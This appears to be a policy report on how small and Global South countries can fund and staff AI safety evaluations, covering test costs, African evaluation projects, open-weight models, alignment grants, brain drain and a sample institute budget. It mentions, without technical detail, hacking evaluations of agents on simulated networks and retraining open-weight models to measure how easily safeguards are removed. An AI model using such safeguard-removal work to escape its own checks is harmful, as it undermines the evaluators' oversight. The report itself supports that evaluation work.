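AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for a harder test, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated company network. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. With open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). At the prices in *TraceBench*, sending 100 million new tokens to Opus 4.6 would cost $500, but a supplier charges a tenth as much for text it has already processed and stored. An institute whose software doesn't use that discount could pay about six times what AISI paid.

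Repeated runs multiply all these figures. Hugging Face estimates that running every test in the $40,000 study eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks. On question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Dropping tasks suits rankings better than safety tests. A harmful request that nearly every model refuses does little to rank them, but a government will want to know if any model complies with it.

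Countries cannot buy access to models before release at a set price. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to top models, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. A small country could pay for a few such specialists and still have no unreleased model to test.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and found twelve with enough public documentation to study. The list shows what teams with little computing power have done, though it is not a census.

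| Project | Who led the model runs | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's part in the Network's two 2025 exercises (two projects) | Singapore | Singapore's platform |
| Uhura: science questions and truthfulness in six languages | Masakhane, an African research community | Companies' online services, with free OpenAI credits |
| AfroBench: 15 types of task in 64 languages | Masakhane, with foreign partners | Google Cloud and OpenAI credits |
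| IrokoBench: three tests in 17 languages | Masakhane, with partner institutions | Five short-term grants and credit schemes |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda: speech recognition | Sunbird | About 20 GPU-hours, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa: a small language model | Lelapa | Eight processors, through donated Microsoft cloud credits |
| SAfriSenti: sentiment in South African tweets | South African universities | University computers and paid cloud services |
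| Medical chatbots and herbal remedies | Georgia Tech and Google Research | Not described |
| Fetal ultrasound scans | University of Barcelona | One standard graphics card |
| Critique of a medical test; review of AI in universities (two projects) | Nobody | No models needed |

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Sunbird's 20 GPU-hours would cost $50 at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a high-end processor. The ultrasound study used scans from hospitals in five African countries, but the analysis was done in Spain. It ran on one ordinary graphics card, so hardware does not explain the location either. Adan and colleagues attribute the division of work to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

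No project documented computing access that would outlast it, mainly because of how donors and companies supply that access. No credit scheme the projects used renews automatically. Amazon's credits last 12 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic grant access for a project, after which researchers must apply again. Sunbird depended on a grant, and Lelapa on credits that Microsoft could withdraw. SAfriSenti's university computers presumably still exist, but its volunteers labelled the data without dedicated funding, so nobody had committed to testing the next model.

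Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. For work on Sunbird's scale, a small annual budget would provide it more reliably than another round of credits.

The low costs need some caution, though, because Sunbird, Lelapa and SAfriSenti worked with small models on speech, language and sentiment. Their projects show that a modest team can design, run and publish a test, but offer little evidence that such a team could run a demanding safety test of a leading agent.

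### What open-weight models make possible

In mid-2026, AISI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used external data on general abilities, estimated the gap at four to eight months.

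The cyber estimate relies on a small set of simulated networks for its long attacks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate is also no guide to how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking skills jumped in April 2026. If that takes a year, the gap will widen again.

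Even so, a small institute can do a lot with a downloadable model a few months behind the best. It can repeat old tests on the same file, keep confidential test cases on its own machines, study the model's internal workings, and retrain the model to see how much work it takes to remove the safeguards. These tests also measure a real local risk, because criminals can download the same file.

The largest models still need a machine with several processors. Llama 3.1 405B, the model from the 2024 pilot, takes up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold it, and would cost $20 an hour to rent at an hourly rate of $2.50 per processor. Renting the machine for 200 hours a year costs $4,000, and renting it all year costs about $175,000. A small team should therefore prepare its tests on a smaller model and rent the large machine only for the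 final runs.

Tests of open-weight models can't show how the closed chatbots that most citizens use will behave. Developers of closed models can add filters, monitor conversations and ban accounts, whereas AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. An institute can buy access to a closed product like any other customer, but only after release. The company may close the institute's account for repeatedly asking for help with fraud, so the institute should get written permission for such tests first. Tests of open models also can't give early warning of what the next closed model will do.

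### Alignment research outside the leading countries

Alignment research doesn't need shared prompts or a rapid response to every new model. Some of it is mathematics or economics and needs almost no computing power. Experimental work often uses open-weight models, so a researcher in Cape Town with fewer processors can study many of the same questions as one in San Francisco.

The best-known recent example from outside the leading AI countries is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, Canada, founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The researchers train the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible. LawZero receives money from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British institute. Scientist AI is still a research programme, and its main contribution so far is a different approach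 that has yet to be proven.

AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, ran a smaller programme, a three-month fellowship on cooperation between AI systems that ended in April 2026. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows from eight countries took part. One worked on the conditions under which similar agents cooperate. Another built a test of whether agents share or withhold private information appropriately, and a pair studied whether agents can represent people faithfully in a debate. The results appeared as posters and talks, so it is too early to judge their influence. Most of the mentors came from organisations abroad, including Google DeepMind and MIT.

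Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers' appeal for donations, put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends took 46% of this. Computing took 2%, or about $410 for three months, although the cloud company Lambda also donated processor time. MATS, a training programme in Berkeley and London, gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, and Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000. The MATS allowance would keep four H100s running day and night. A fellow in Cape Town could do theory or test small models on $410, but could not train many models.

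The same non-profit also won a $134,000 grant from the British institute's Challenge Fund to study evaluation methods, and its director led a team that completed four of the institute's research bounties. The fund is open to foreign universities and non-profits and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. For a new group, such grants are a realistic way to pay for one or two researchers.

Larger grants are harder to win. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, about one in thirteen. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most applications may have come from those eight, so this doesn't show that the selection was unfair, but it suggests that opening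 a fund to applicants worldwide does little for a country that hasn't yet trained people to write strong proposals.

The grants may not last either. In February 2026, AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer. The fund's page later said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that the region's two best-known small training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and a fellowship in Mexico City, have also closed. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is still growing and lists a six-month part-time research programme that pays $600 a month plus a computing budget. In Bogotá, organisers held a research event for $104 per participant. According to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, they were limited by how much time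 a volunteer with a full-time job could give. Paying one organiser a salary might therefore do more for a country than funding several more events.

### Whether trained people stay

General migration figures are discouraging. The World Bank's *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI* used LinkedIn data to compare how many skilled technology workers left each country with how many arrived. In Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa, between two and three left for each one who arrived. In Nigeria and Bangladesh, between three and four did. These ratios don't give the share of workers who left. A ratio of three could mean that 3% left and 1% arrived, or that 30% left and 10% arrived.

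Researchers who leave often stay abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions. China has well-funded laboratories to attract them back, so a country without such laboratories may find it even harder to bring its researchers home.

Most of the evidence on safety researchers specifically concerns whether they stay in the field, not whether they stay in their country. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* states that about 80% of the programme's alumni work in AI safety or security. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows joined the company. Sending people to such programmes is a good way for a small country to train them, but relying on them to return and staff an institute is risky.

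Programmes at home have had weaker results so far. Only 4% of Condor Camp's participants were in AI safety positions when its organisers wrote Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*. These were short camps for students, though, so comparing them with MATS would be unfair. The organisers then held a camp in South Africa with 24 participants. Manifund reports that some of them founded the first AI safety groups at two universities, and that two (8%) worked on evaluations for the British institute.

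Training researchers without creating jobs for them may only speed up their departure. GSMA's *The Africa AI Language Model Project* finds that Africa invests too little in evaluation skills and is losing senior experts to Europe and the Gulf. The report recommends remote work and closer ties with Africans abroad. A national institute could help more directly by offering permanent jobs in which researchers run tests and publish under their own names.

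### Four routes compared

A country can join a network as a spoke, found a stand-alone institute, form a regional network of equals, or rely on other countries' results.

| Route | Cost | Quality control | Independence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke | Low, and the hub may pay | The hub checks the spoke | Low unless the spoke can run models | Depends on the hub's money and access |
| Stand-alone institute | Highest | Its own checks only | High for open models, limited for closed ones | Depends on one government |
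| Regional network of equals | Medium, since each member needs engineers | Members repeat each other's tests | High within the agreed methods | Can survive the loss of a member |
| Others' results | A few analysts' salaries | Whatever the authors publish | None over topics or timing | Depends on others continuing to publish |

A spoke gets a working method immediately, and a good hub will notice the spoke's mistakes. But India's partners have waited more than a year for their hub, and Kenya took part in the joint exercises without gaining a documented way to rerun its own tasks.

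A stand-alone institute can choose its own subjects, but it has no partner to catch an error like Singapore's in the 2024 pilot. Spending more wouldn't solve the access problem either, because even the British institute, with its hundred specialists, lost access to new models in September 2026.

On these criteria, a regional network of equals looks best. Three neighbouring countries could share the cost of translators, repeat a sample of each other's runs and keep going if one withdrew. There is little evidence that anyone has done this for safety tests. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick off* promised a directory, career guides and occasional events, which help people to meet but don't produce comparable scores. Digital Watch lists speakers from Kenya, India, the United Nations, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation at the launch of the Global South network. Those contacts are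 promising, but a network funded by one company or foundation would be no more durable than a spoke.

A country can sensibly rely on others for tests that few can run. Hugging Face argues that reusing each expensive result once would save more than all the methods for shortening tests. But a country can only reuse results from tests that somebody else has run, and no foreign institute is likely to test every local fraud in every local language. The country's analysts also need enough practical experience to spot a bad test when they read a foreign institute's reports.

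A small country could also combine these routes. It could run open-weight and local-language tests itself, exchange samples with one or two neighbours, join larger exercises as a spoke, and use published results for the most dangerous tests. This would cost more than any of the cheap routes alone, but the work could continue if one partner left.

### A team of ten

The following budget is for ten staff in an invented middle-income country, with $850,000 a year to spend. The salaries, workloads and overheads are assumptions, but the unit prices for computing and fellowships come from the programmes above.

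| Item | Yearly cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten staff | $500,000 | $50,000 each, including taxes |
| Marking in three languages | $19,000 | Two rounds of 12,600 marks, three minutes each, $15 an hour |
| Agent tests | $16,000 | 8,000 attempts at $2 each |
| Rented eight-processor machine | $20,000 | 1,000 hours at $20 |
| Alignment experiments | $48,000 | Two researchers, each with a quarter of the MATS computing allowance |
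| Four three-month fellowships | $82,000 | The Cape Town price |
| Office, security and legal advice | $60,000 | Assumption |
| Visits to partners and outside review | $40,000 | Assumption |
| Reserve | $65,000 | Also covers answers from closed models |

Computing for agents, open-weight models and alignment experiments takes about a tenth of the budget. Four of the staff are engineers, three write tests and analyse results, two do alignment research and one manages the institute. At least two people should know how to do each essential job. If everyone has a 20% chance of leaving each year, an institute has a 49% chance of losing its only agent specialist within three years. If it starts with two specialists and replaces neither, the chance of losing both is about 24%.

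In the first six months, the team downloads an open-weight model, repeats a published test and compares the model's answers, question by question, with a partner's. The team then writes 700 fraud and health requests in each of three languages and tests three models, with two people marking every answer. For a model that responds safely 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points in each language.

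Agent tests begin in the second half of the year, with simulated tools and no internet connection. In each round, the team gives four models five attempts at each of 100 tasks, or 2,000 attempts in total. The budget covers two rounds a year, plus as many attempts again for trial runs and faults. If the success rate is near 50% and half the variance comes from differences between tasks, each model's score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to find large weaknesses but not to rank similar models.

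The team leaves larger institutes to run hacking tests with internet access, trials of dangerous biology and pre-release tests. In exchange for its language tests, the team can ask them for early warnings and the right to keep all shared items and code. It should also insist on running part of every joint test itself, even if the hub could do it more cheaply.

If the government halves the budget to $425,000, the institute can keep five staff, both rounds of language tests, one round of agent tests, the rented machine and its partners. It would have to give up the fellowships and its own alignment research. The smallest AISI Challenge Fund grant would pay one alignment researcher's salary for about a year, long enough to look for more funding but not to build a programme.
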